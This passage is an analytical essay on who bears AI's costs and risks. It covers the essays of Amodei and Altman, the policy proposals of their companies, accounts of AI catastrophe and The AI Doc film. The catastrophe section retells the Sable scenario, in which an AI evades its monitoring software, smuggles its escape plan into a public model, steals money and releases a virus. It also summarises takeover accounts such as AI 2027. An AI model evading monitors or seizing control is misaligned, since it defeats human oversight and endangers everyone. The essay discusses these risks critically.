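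Amodei also warns that automation could make development harder for countries that have not yet industrialised, and that people who refuse the new technologies could fall behind and become an underclass. He discusses work last of his five topics. He expects people to remain employable for a while, because even if AI is better at most things, workers can specialise in the rest. In the long run, he thinks AI will become so cheap and capable that the present economy stops making sense. He leaves the solution to "a broader societal conversation", adding that a universal basic income would probably be only a small part of it.

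Fifteen months later, the long run had come much closer. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), repeats a prediction he first made in 2025, that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He accepts that economies have always recovered from new machines before. A machine would take over part of a job, workers would do more of the remaining part, and when nothing remained they would move to other work. He bets "pretty strongly" against a repeat, for four reasons:

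- AI is improving faster than people can retrain.
- It covers so wide a range of mental work that junior staff in finance, consulting and law could all be in trouble at once, with no similar job to move to.
- It is climbing from the bottom of the ability ladder, so those with lower intellectual ability could end up as an unemployed or badly paid "underclass".
- Companies quickly train away the weaknesses that would have left gaps for people to fill.

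The second and third reasons suggest that different people will lose out. Junior lawyers and consultants are mostly graduates, and few people would call them low in intellectual ability. A programme that helped them change careers might do nothing for the people Amodei expects to be unable to adapt.

Unlike Altman, Amodei estimates how much his own industry could gain. He imagines AI companies, chipmakers and related businesses earning about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion in total, with personal fortunes reaching the trillions. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American output, equivalent to about $600 billion today. Elon Musk's fortune had already passed that, at roughly $700 billion. Amodei worries that ordinary citizens will lose political influence once the economy no longer needs their work.

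He writes that the water use of data centres isn't a problem and that banning them would not address the real concerns, so he does not count those who live beside one among the people who will lose out from AI.

Press coverage changed the emphasis of Amodei's essay. Amodei lists economic disruption fourth of five dangers, after hostile AI systems, terrorism and seizures of power, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) began its list of his warnings with "massive job loss". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

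### Do the two men tell the same story?

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about 10,000 words long, with Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (2024), an essay of about 1,000 words published weeks earlier. Its central concept is the "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared vision, backed by an institution, of a desirable future that science and technology will bring about. Scholars first applied the concept to governments, but Barkett applies it to companies, which citizens cannot vote out.

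Barkett uses close reading to examine how each essay treats risk and uncertainty, then what the essays have in common despite differences in length and style. One scholar did all the reading, without the checks on agreement between coders that the better news studies used. Barkett finds four shared moves, and the passages support some of them better than others.

"Self-exemption" means criticising grand prophecies and then making one's own. The term fits Amodei well, because he complains about AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation" and then predicts a doubled human lifespan. The evidence for applying it to Altman is one sentence, in which he concedes that AI "will not be an entirely positive story". He admits risk there but doesn't exempt himself from anything.

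Barkett's "teleological naturalization" means presenting AGI as the next step in history. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and puts the Intelligence Age next. He sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked", which leaves out everyone who chose to pay for it. But he also writes that "human will" paves the path, which implies choice. Barkett's evidence for Amodei is a passage about democracy and Enlightenment values, where Amodei says only that humanity tends in that direction. Better evidence appears near the start of the essay, where Amodei writes that AI's basic development and many of its benefits seem "inevitable" unless the risks derail everything. Barkett also overstates Amodei's confidence about politics by treating "eternal 1991" as a prediction that liberal democracy will triumph permanently. Amodei calls that triumph "not guaranteed,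 perhaps not even likely".

The evidence is strongest for "qualified acknowledgment", in which an author concedes a problem and then overrides it. Altman raises the loss of jobs but replies, "I have no fear that we'll run out of things to do", and observes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Barkett goes too far in saying that Altman concedes risk only in the sentence about a story that is not entirely positive. Altman also concedes a risk in the passage on jobs, and heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reported two more: if computing power stays scarce, wars could break out over it and AI could become a tool for the rich.

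Barkett uses "implicit indispensability" to mean that the authors make their companies seem necessary without presenting them as businesses. The paper counts two mentions of Anthropic in Amodei's essay, but there are at least four. Amodei also writes that "powerful market forces" drive AI, and that companies praising its benefits can sound like propagandists. Barkett is more convincing about the poor and the sick, who appear throughout as people to help but never make decisions. Amodei ends by thanking seven named readers, as well as colleagues at Anthropic. The seven include an economist and a political writer, but nobody who speaks for the countries whose future he describes.

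Barkett did not build the argument on the later essays, so they are a useful test of it. *The Gentle Singularity* fits the pattern closely, even following its mention of lost jobs with "on the other hand". *The Adolescence of Technology* fits much less well, because Amodei spends pages on unemployment without explaining it away and discusses Anthropic's own valuation. He still exempts himself from "quasi-religious" thinking about AI, though his essay begins with a "rite of passage" and ends with "our spirit and our soul". He also goes further on inevitability than before, writing that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor.

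Barkett argues that competitors write alike because companies at the frontier need to justify an authority that nobody voted to give them. Barkett concedes that imitation, coordination and market pressure may explain part of the likeness. Shared history may also explain some of it, since Amodei worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Two essays aren't enough to separate these explanations. Barkett suggests comparing Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which would put them to the test.

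### The argument about inevitability

Inevitability matters most for the question of who pays. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that technology leaders and investors promote visions of AGI as "unavoidable", and that this helps them raise money, discourage regulation and cast private companies as the rightful stewards of the future. Put together with Barkett's, the argument runs roughly like this:

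1. People who ought to know present AGI as something that will arrive whatever anyone does.
2. If it will arrive anyway, building it no longer looks like a decision that particular companies and investors made.
3. Without a decision, readers have no alternative to compare it with, such as slower development or development by a public body.
4. Lost jobs then look like bad weather, which people must adapt to, and nobody asks whether the builders should pay.

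In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence is "inherently part of the technological path we are on", and that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. Amodei calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on.

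That may be correct, but even if the world can't stop, each company is still responsible for what it does in the meantime. Similarly, a factory owner may be right that competitors would pollute the river anyway and still owe something to the people downstream.

The last step of the critics' argument is the weakest, because believing that a technology is coming doesn't commit anyone to a view about who should pay for it. Amodei, for example, thinks powerful AI was probably inevitable but also wants higher taxes on those it enriches, perhaps including a special tax on AI companies. The critics' argument fits *The Gentle Singularity* much better than *The Adolescence of Technology*.

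Belsunces Gonçalves also argues that nobody can check promises about AGI because they are set in a distant, undefined future. Some of these leaders' forecasts do have dates, however, such as Amodei's prediction about entry-level jobs, which can be checked by about 2030. Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and by January 2026 Amodei was reporting that AI models were making progress on unsolved mathematical problems. The promises about who will share the gains are much harder to check because they seldom include a date or an amount.

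### Warnings and self-interest

Amodei and OpenAI's leaders give warnings as well as reassurance, though critics sometimes write as if company leaders only reassure people. OpenAI's leaders warn about concentrated power. In *Our principles*, OpenAI describes a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence, and says it prefers one in which people hold power in a decentralised way. Altman said at a 2026 summit that "we can choose to either empower people or concentrate power", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. In another note that year, which TechRadar covered in *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rejected total automation of the economy.

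A warning can be sincere and still help the company. Barkett points out that admitting risks makes an author look serious, which makes the optimistic parts more believable. The newsletter fasterplease, which favours rapid growth, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer" in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, but still treats his essay as a serious attempt to inform as well as persuade. Because readers can't see a leader's motives, it is more useful for them to ask what the leader would lose under the remedy he or she prefers.

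Altman's warning in *The Intelligence Age* that AI could become a tool for the rich is weak evidence of sincerity, because his remedy is to build more computing infrastructure, which OpenAI needs anyway. Barkett reads Altman as promising to put AI "into the hands of as many people as possible", but in the essay those words follow "If we want to" and are part of the case for building. Amodei's proposed tax is better evidence because it would cost him and Anthropic money, though only if a government passes it. Denying advanced chips to China, as he urges, would slow some of Anthropic's competitors. He also says Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it spoke up for regulation, so its advocacy doesn't seem to have hurt the company.

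### Who would pay, and who would decide?

In April 2026 OpenAI published its own plan for sharing the gains, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". Its proposals include a public wealth fund, fast-acting safety nets and quicker expansion of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, also reports proposals for higher capital gains taxes for top earners, corporate taxes on AI earnings and trials of a four-day week at full pay. According to the website Corsummit, AI companies would provide some of the fund's starting money, and every American citizen would have a stake in it.

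The two companies' main proposals are more definite than anything in *The Gentle Singularity*. They differ in who would pay and who would have a claim.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would receive | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive taxes (Amodei) | The wealthy, perhaps AI companies | Not specified | Governments |
| Giving away 80% of the co-founders' wealth (Amodei) | Anthropic's co-founders | Causes the donors choose | The donors |
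| Paying employees whose work has lost its economic value (Amodei) | Employers | Their own employees | Employers |
| Public wealth fund (OpenAI's April paper) | Partly AI companies | Every American citizen | A national manager |
| Automatic safety nets (OpenAI's April paper) | Public budgets | People hit by economic disruption | Governments |

The wealth fund would share a gain equally, so, as in the town example, it would not compensate the people who lost most. The safety nets come closer to compensation. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes them as triggering automatically, so a laid-off worker would not have to wait for politicians to agree there was a crisis.

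A fund for American citizens would also leave out everyone else, including a call-centre worker in Manila who lost a job to an American company's AI. OpenAI's plan offers slightly more to people near data centres than Amodei's essay does. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* reports that OpenAI wants data centres to cover their own energy costs and bring in local tax revenue.

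*OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (Carter, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the transition should follow "a democratic process that gives people real power". The company invited public comments and offered research grants of up to $100,000, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, according to savvymonk's *OpenAI's Blueprint for the AI Economy*. But people can only comment on a plan that OpenAI has already drafted, and OpenAI chooses which research to fund. Amodei consulted an even narrower group. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he thanks many Anthropic staff and eight named people, mostly academics and policy specialists, for their comments, but none of the eight represents the junior office workers he expects to lose their jobs.

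Some critics doubted that OpenAI meant what it wrote. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reported the charge that the paper was a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Fortune he hoped OpenAI would now engage constructively "instead of attacking politicians pushing the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing". His remark suggests that OpenAI is better judged by whether it supports those politicians when a bill comes up than by what it writes.

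On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. AI companies would agree on the limits together. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety grows, Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

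In 2023, the same two men described superintelligence as part of the path the world was already on. They now present it as something a company could decline to build, which weakens the claim that AI leaders always hide the choice. But they ask AI companies to make the commitment, and they want to prevent a loss to humanity as a whole, so a junior accountant could still lose a job to a system well within the limits.

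## Whom do accounts of AI catastrophe describe as the victims?

Altman and Brockman presented their limits on superintelligence as a way to protect humanity as a whole. Writers who warn of an AI catastrophe also usually describe humanity as the victim, but they disagree about what would happen to it. Some accounts say everyone would die, while others say most people would die, or that people would survive but lose all control over their future. One account also describes at length the workers, artists and voters who would lose out well before such a catastrophe.

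### Four accounts

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far cleverer than people would kill everyone. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that began studying the dangers of AI long before ChatGPT. They argue that training gives an AI goals nobody chose, much as evolution rewarded having children but produced people who use contraception. The AI would pursue those goals and have no use for anyone. According to *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the book's website, it would be unlikely to care about humans "even a small amount". People would die because of this indifference, regardless of who they were or what they had done.

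Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the argument with a story, which the blogger Scott Alexander retells in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025). A company called DeepAI builds an AI called Sable and tests it on hard mathematics, using all the company's chips at once. Sable plans its escape without alerting its monitoring software, and smuggles the plan into a weaker model that DeepAI sells to the public. Copies of that model steal cryptocurrency, rent computers and recruit human helpers, some of whom think Sable is their boyfriend. Sable then releases a virus that feels like a slight cold and, a month later, gives each infected person an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Desperate for cures, people hand over huge amounts of computing power and let AI make up for the lost work. Once Sable can keep its own machines running, it kills everyone, either deliberately or because its factories boil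 the oceans. The story mainly shows humans being deceived or falling ill, with no further real chance to refuse the system once DeepAI has built it.

In *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the victim is still nearly all of humanity, but people have more to decide, and readers can see who might have chosen differently. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) quotes the scenario's two endings with some scorn. In "Slowdown", AI turns out to be "unimaginably amazing in almost every way". In "Race", humanity dies out, leaving only some human-like pets that sit in offices and approve of everything they see. Alexander, who worked on the scenario, approvingly calls it a "boring story". An AI goes wrong during internal testing, the company releases it for the usual commercial reasons, and people gradually let it run the economy because that makes economic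 sense. Defence officials keep going because they fear losing to China.

In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre names many more victims. He writes that AGI would at the very least make incomes much more unequal, and could leave most workers with nothing of economic value to offer, even after retraining. Artists and programmers already feel they must use AI or see others undercut their rates. Voters could lose their democracies. All of this follows from customers using the systems in permitted ways that earn money for the seller, and requires no malfunction. Aguirre then expects a serious danger of war between rival powers, followed by the loss of human control.

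Aguirre is also the most explicit about who acts and who gains. Aguirre describes "a handful of massive private companies" racing one another and says the result will make some people "very, very rich". Competition also drives much of what happens in this account. In one example, a chief executive takes an AI's advice because it keeps turning out to be good, until the job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead".

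The fourth account comes from the Hinton Lectures, which Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and had joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation that September. As Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*, he defined an AI takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals when Donald Trump could no more stop them than a member of the audience could. He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during the takeover or soon afterwards. Even survivors would have lost their "sovereignty and self-determination". In a statement two months earlier, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), Christiano had written that most people would probably die, which also allows for some survivors.

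Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes the best-known line from the lectures, in which Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death "for most people in this room". The headline replaced "most people in this room" with "you". But the audience was in a rich country, where most people can expect to live for decades. An 85-year-old, or someone living through a deadly epidemic, could face the same risk from AI and still be much more likely to die of something else.

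### If everyone dies

The publisher of Yudkowsky and Soares describes superintelligence as a "global suicide bomb". If that is accurate, everyone seems to be a victim. A chief executive would be as exposed as a street vendor, because money can't buy distance from something that is using up the whole planet, and as vulnerable, because both would die. Nobody would be left to benefit or be compensated. Beck's slogan about smog would describe such a catastrophe more accurately than it describes smog. On this view, asking how the losses fall across groups wastes time that could go into preventing them.

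This is hard to fault as a description of the final outcome, though a child would lose more years than a pensioner. But the argument rests on a premise that a review of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, judges unproven. The premise depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last two affect who the victims are, because a partly successful takeover would leave survivors, as would a disaster before any takeover. MIRI's own *Summary* (2026) of a proposed treaty uses a looser term than "everyone dies", describing the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods as "catastrophe".

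The image of a suicide bomb also contains a division. The bomber and the bystanders die together, but only the bomber chose to.

### Who chooses the risk?

Suppose two people each face a 5% chance of being killed by AI. If they live, the first gains 100 and the second gains 1. Both count their own death as a loss of 500, an arbitrary figure. The first person can expect a gain of 70 (95% of 100 minus 5% of 500), and the second can expect a loss of about 24 (95% of 1 minus 5% of 500). The first therefore has a reason to accept the risk and the second has a reason to refuse it, even though the risk is the same for both, because the first gains more by surviving.

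Someone who gains G by surviving and counts death as a loss of L should accept the risk only if the chance of death is below G/(G + L). That limit is about 17% for the first person and 0.2% for the second. If the chance is between those figures, they will disagree about accepting it, even if they agree on every fact about AI. The first could win the second's consent by compensating them, since a gain of 70 exceeds a loss of 24. That gain could compensate two people in the second's position, but not three. A founder who puts billions of bystanders at risk would need an enormous gain to compensate them, and would have to give most of it away.

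How much the difference in gains matters depends on the size of the risk. At a 95% chance of death, the first person, who stands to gain 100, would expect to lose 470, and the second, who stands to gain 1, would expect to lose 475. Both should refuse, and the difference in their gains hardly matters. Astral Codex Ten puts MIRI's estimate at around 95 to 99%, so for Yudkowsky and Soares, "everyone dies" covers nearly everything that matters, even for deciding whether to take the risk.

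Most experts give lower figures. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a report from MIRI's governance team, write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Amodei has put the chance of something going wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. In the example, the person who stands to gain 100 would accept a 10% risk and the other would not, so who decides matters more at these lower odds.

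The people who decide would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful. But the first person in the example could die too and still accepts a risk 80 times higher than the second would accept. Executives may also believe that refusing would achieve nothing. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk joined the race to superintelligence because it would happen without him.

Some people inside the companies object to the companies making the choice. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a resignation post quoted by Hopkins (2026) in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*. Coxon also argued in the post that safety decisions should not stay inside company discussions, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End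 Of The Decade'*. The phrase "our lives" again treats everyone as a single group of victims, but Coxon, unlike the 2023 statement on extinction, names the companies taking the risk.

Christiano now sits on the board of OpenAI, one of those companies. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year*, finds the position absurd and asks why anyone who believed the warnings wouldn't be "ripping the wires out of the walls". Christiano has said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. A board member is also one of the few people who can refuse on others' behalf, and Christiano's advice to the companies is fairly close to refusal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes Christiano as saying of their work on better algorithms that "they should stop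 that right now".

### Harm without extinction

Christiano's estimates suggest that much of the danger falls short of extinction. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer 10% than 1%. Wilkins quotes a higher figure, "maybe 20 percent", for the chance that within a year AI stops people from living normally because they are dead, enslaved or suffering "collateral damage". If both figures reflect the same beliefs, up to half of the danger Christiano sees in the coming year is something other than a completed takeover. That could include collateral damage, which would harm only some people.

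(Wilkins also reports a coin toss as perhaps the best odds for "the next year or so". In Wells's fuller account, the coin toss covers three years and assumes that developers go as fast as they can.)

Experts who expect different futures also expect different victims. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion into three groups. Those who hold the extinction doctrine think humanity will lose control of superintelligence and then die out or permanently lose power. Those who hold the dominance doctrine think the developers will stay in control and the first to succeed could easily disarm everyone else, so the victims are all the people outside the winning country or company. Those who hold the replacement doctrine think AI will take over much of people's work while the economy carries on, and that people who own no capital are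 the most likely to lose out. The first two groups largely agree about how powerful AI will become and how soon, but they disagree about whether anyone will be able to control it, and therefore about whether the winners of the race would also be victims.

Aguirre connects the first two doctrines by arguing that if one government seemed about to win, its rivals would have strong reasons to attack before it did, perhaps starting by sabotaging training runs or striking chip factories. Such a war would first kill people living near the targets, and it could happen even if no one ever built superintelligence.

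### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh fits these harms into the idea of existential risk by distinguishing decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk leads to catastrophe through an abrupt, overwhelming event, typically a takeover by superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that interact and wear down a society's ability to recover, until a shock the society could once have absorbed causes it to collapse. The smaller harms Kasirzadeh lists are manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and violations of rights.

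Suppose AI takes over many office jobs and a city's tax revenue falls. The city cuts its hospital budget and its computer security staff. Fake videos of officials have also led people to ignore public announcements. A cyberattack then shuts down the water supply, and residents don't believe the warning to boil what is left. Each of these problems is survivable alone. An accumulative catastrophe would need failures like them to spread through many societies at once.

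In accounts of a sudden takeover, a clerk who lost a job to AI dies on the same day as a colleague who kept one, and the layoff doesn't affect the story. In accounts of an accumulative catastrophe, the clerk has been harmed for years before the disaster, and the layoff is one of its causes. A writer of the second kind of account has to specify who lost a job, whose hospital closed and who stopped trusting the news, because the plot depends on how these unequal harms lead to the shared one.

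A catastrophe can be slow without being accumulative. In *AI 2027* and Aguirre's chief executive example, control shifts gradually, but each step may benefit the person who takes it, at least for a while. Amadori and colleagues place both gradual transfers like these and sudden takeovers under the extinction doctrine. The Sable story is decisive throughout. Of the four accounts, only Aguirre's essay has a large accumulative element, and it also names the most victims.

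Researchers disagree about whether accumulated harms could end in existential catastrophe. Scher and colleagues list many of the same dangers, including economic upheaval, war, engineered diseases and police-state surveillance, and conclude that "humanity can probably survive them." They reserve the word "irreversible" for AI that takes power itself. Their view seems right for any one of these dangers, but Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is about all of them together, and it requires each harm to make the next one harder to repair. Societies sometimes become more resilient after damage instead. Nobody has observed either outcome with advanced AI. The clerk's loss is real whether or not it leads to a collapse, so an account of whom AI harms needs to include it.

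Kasirzadeh's distinction also narrows an older disagreement. Soon after the 2023 statement on extinction, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that extinction should not be a global priority, because attention is limited and AI's biased decisions and effects on workers and privacy were already well documented. They treated the two sets of risks as competing for attention. Surveys and experiments can test whether discussing one lowers concern about the other. If Kasirzadeh is right, a government that protected workers and privacy would also be reducing existential risk.

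### Who would pay for a halt?

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban further progress in AI, probably for decades. Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement to do this. It would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require approval above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do the most advanced research would have to stop some of it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would give up useful new AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would take losses.

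A long halt would hurt investors, and if Amodei is right about what powerful AI could do for medicine, it would also hurt patients, some of whom would die waiting for a cure. But some workers would gain. A junior lawyer whose job only a better model could do would keep it for longer, though a translator who has already lost clients to AI would not get them back, because people could go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues point out that a halt would help to prevent mass unemployment, and that people who don't fear a takeover might back it for that reason.

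Lindsay suspects that AI companies have an interest in frightening people, since safety rules would make it harder for new competitors to catch up. This suspicion is reasonable for licensing schemes that only large companies can afford, but much less so for a halt, which would forbid the largest companies from doing what their investors are paying for.

Enforcement could kill people. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that Yudkowsky and Soares would have the coalition bomb the data centres of a country that refused to stop, even if that country threatened nuclear retaliation. He describes this as ordinary arms control, in which governments must at least appear willing to strike in the worst case. If they did strike, people near the data centres and people within reach of the retaliation would die to protect everyone else. They would bear the risk from enforcement in addition to the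 risk from AI that everyone faces.

### Whose worst case?

Aguirre suggests asking, for each danger, whether any institution would effectively prevent it. The answer depends on where a person lives. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) argue in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* that weak regulation does the most damage to already disadvantaged groups, particularly in countries that buy AI but don't produce it. Their governments can't easily order a foreign developer to stop, and they may have little money to help people who lose their work.

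The ethicists Gwagwa and Mollema also question the catastrophe stories, arguing that people decide which scenario is worst by comparing AI with their own idea of intelligence, which varies between cultures. Someone who draws on Ubuntu, an African tradition of thought that defines people through their relations with others, might pick a different worst case from an American developer. Their own worst case, which they find more realistic than rogue superintelligence, is that rich countries and companies write the rules for AI and everyone else has to live under them.

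A blunter version of the criticism is that extinction by AI is a worry for people in wealthy countries with few nearer dangers. This has some force as a complaint about priorities, since a family without clean water has more urgent problems than Sable. But the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. If AI kills everyone, it will kill people in Lagos and Dhaka as well as people in San Francisco. Those in Lagos and Dhaka will have had the least say in the decision and probably the smallest share of the profits, which puts them close to the second person in the example, who should refuse any risk above 0.2%. They therefore have a stronger complaint about the risk of extinction than the executives and researchers who discuss it most.

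The reply rests on the assumption that poor people have little to gain from AI, which would be wrong if even part of the medical progress Amodei expects reached them. A parent whose children are at risk of malaria might value a cure far more than an executive values another billion dollars, and might reasonably accept a risk that a healthy European would refuse. Such parents would need a say both in whether companies take the risk and in whether governments stop AI development.

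*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft treaty, cites a proposal for distributing the benefits of safe AI around the world while restricting the most dangerous systems. Scher and colleagues would also offer member countries security, as well as access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But the United States and China would be the only initial members of the executive council in charge of their agreement, and Scher and colleagues expect any later council members to be states with significant power or leverage over AI development. Poor countries would probably have no seat on the council even if they joined the agreement, though they could face economic sanctions for staying out.

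## Whose lives do documentaries and films about AI show?

A film about AI has to show particular people, whereas an essay can warn of a danger to humanity without describing anyone. The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) often shows one of its directors, Daniel Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*. He and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, were each expecting a first child. They presented the film at the Sundance festival in January 2026, and it opened in American cinemas in March. It reached Netflix in September, giving it a potential audience of "hundreds of millions of people", according to the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026). The Center is a non-profit whose three co-founders appear in the film.

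Reviews are good evidence of what a film contains and in what order, especially when favorable and unfavorable reviews describe the same scenes, but they are much weaker evidence of how other people respond to it.

### Is this a good time to have a child?

Roher asked many of the people he interviewed about having a child now. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) reports that one answered, "now is the best possible time in human history to have a child". According to TheZvi's *Movie Review*, Eliezer Yudkowsky said he would not have one in the present circumstances, and Dario Amodei advised people to do what they would have done anyway. Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, mentioned friends working on AI risk who think "their kids won't see high school". Tallerico's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* (2026) opens with that remark.

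The idea of using parenthood came when the producers noticed that both directors were expecting children. In Focus Features' *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, the producer Daniel Kwan calls this the team's first "aha" moment. Roher told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Newsday, that he appears in the film as "sort of a proxy for everyone".

The question makes a forecast matter to an ordinary decision and gives the danger a rough date, since American children start high school at about 14. But it draws attention to future harms more than to those AI has already caused. A baby has no job to lose and no income from drawing or translating, so a father who worries about a baby's future is mostly worrying about what AI may do later. A film would have to ask a different question to show the people AI has already harmed.

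It also puts the film-maker and the chief executive in the same position. Altman was about to become a father as well, and Silverstein (2026), in *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, describes the half-laugh, half-gasp in the cinema when Altman told Roher, "No, I'm not scared. I'm expecting in March." As fathers, they have the same thing to fear, but Altman runs OpenAI and has far more influence than Roher over how large the danger becomes. If AI goes well, their children may not benefit equally either. Tallerico doubts that everyone would get the personal tutors and doctors that the optimists promise: Elon Musk's children could have them, but "when has life-changing technology been made available to everyone?"

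TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) criticizes the film more harshly, for repeatedly cutting back to Roher's face and ending up being about relieving his anxiety. TheZvi considers this focus on Roher a strength, because he doesn't hide that he believes whoever spoke to him last. Both descriptions seem accurate. It is honest for a director to show his confusion, but doing so takes up screen time that could have gone to someone else.

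### What viewers hear first

TheZvi worries about extinction and calls the film brilliant. Emily Bender, a linguist and a critic of the AI industry whom Roher interviewed, thinks it is terrible. Yet TheZvi's account of the running order largely agrees with the one in Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*. After a short explanation of how language models work, the film goes roughly like this:

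1. People who fear extinction explain why a more capable AI might treat humans as road builders treat ants.
2. Roher's wife, the film-maker Caroline Lindy, asks him to find some hope, and he talks to optimists, who say that technology has always made life better.
3. Critics such as Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru bring up deepfakes, inequality, lost jobs, and the power and water that AI uses.
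4. Several speakers describe a race between companies and countries. Harris proposes a narrow path between building AI at full speed and stopping altogether.
5. Roher interviews three chief executives: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.
6. After a false ending, Roher calls on viewers to act.

The film therefore turns to immediate harms after it has set up a choice between extinction and paradise, so a viewer has reason to see them as complications in a larger story. TheZvi says so openly: since the film had already covered the risk of extinction, "I will allow this, you do have to cover your bases."

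Reviewers with different opinions of the film agree that it includes these harms, but differ on whether they get enough time. Silverstein, writing for the festival, says the film-makers don't brush them aside, and lists suicides linked to ChatGPT, deepfake abuse, apps that generate nude images and the environmental impact of data centres. Tallerico thinks the "nudify" apps and the suicides get "a bit of time, but too little compared to the rest". TheZvi, who would have been happy with less, reports that this part of the film raises concerns "without digging into any of the particular claims", and that deepfakes, inequality and the loss of work get the most attention.

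None of them gives a count in minutes, but the treatment had to be thin. The film lasts 104 minutes, and Roher and Tyrell interviewed more than 40 people for it. Even with no animation, narration or scenes of family life, each person would get at most 2.6 minutes on average. That is enough time for a speaker to say that deepfakes ruin lives, but not to tell the story of someone whose life was ruined.

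The choice of speakers adds to the problem. Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* sorts 18 of them into four camps: seven warn of disaster, five work on the ethics of AI or report critically on the industry, two are enthusiasts, and four lead AI companies. All 18 appear as experts, executives, writers or campaigners. None of the reviews mentions an interview with a laid-off worker, a target of deepfake abuse or a bereaved parent. If the film has no such interviews, viewers hear about people already harmed by AI only from others, as they often do in the news.

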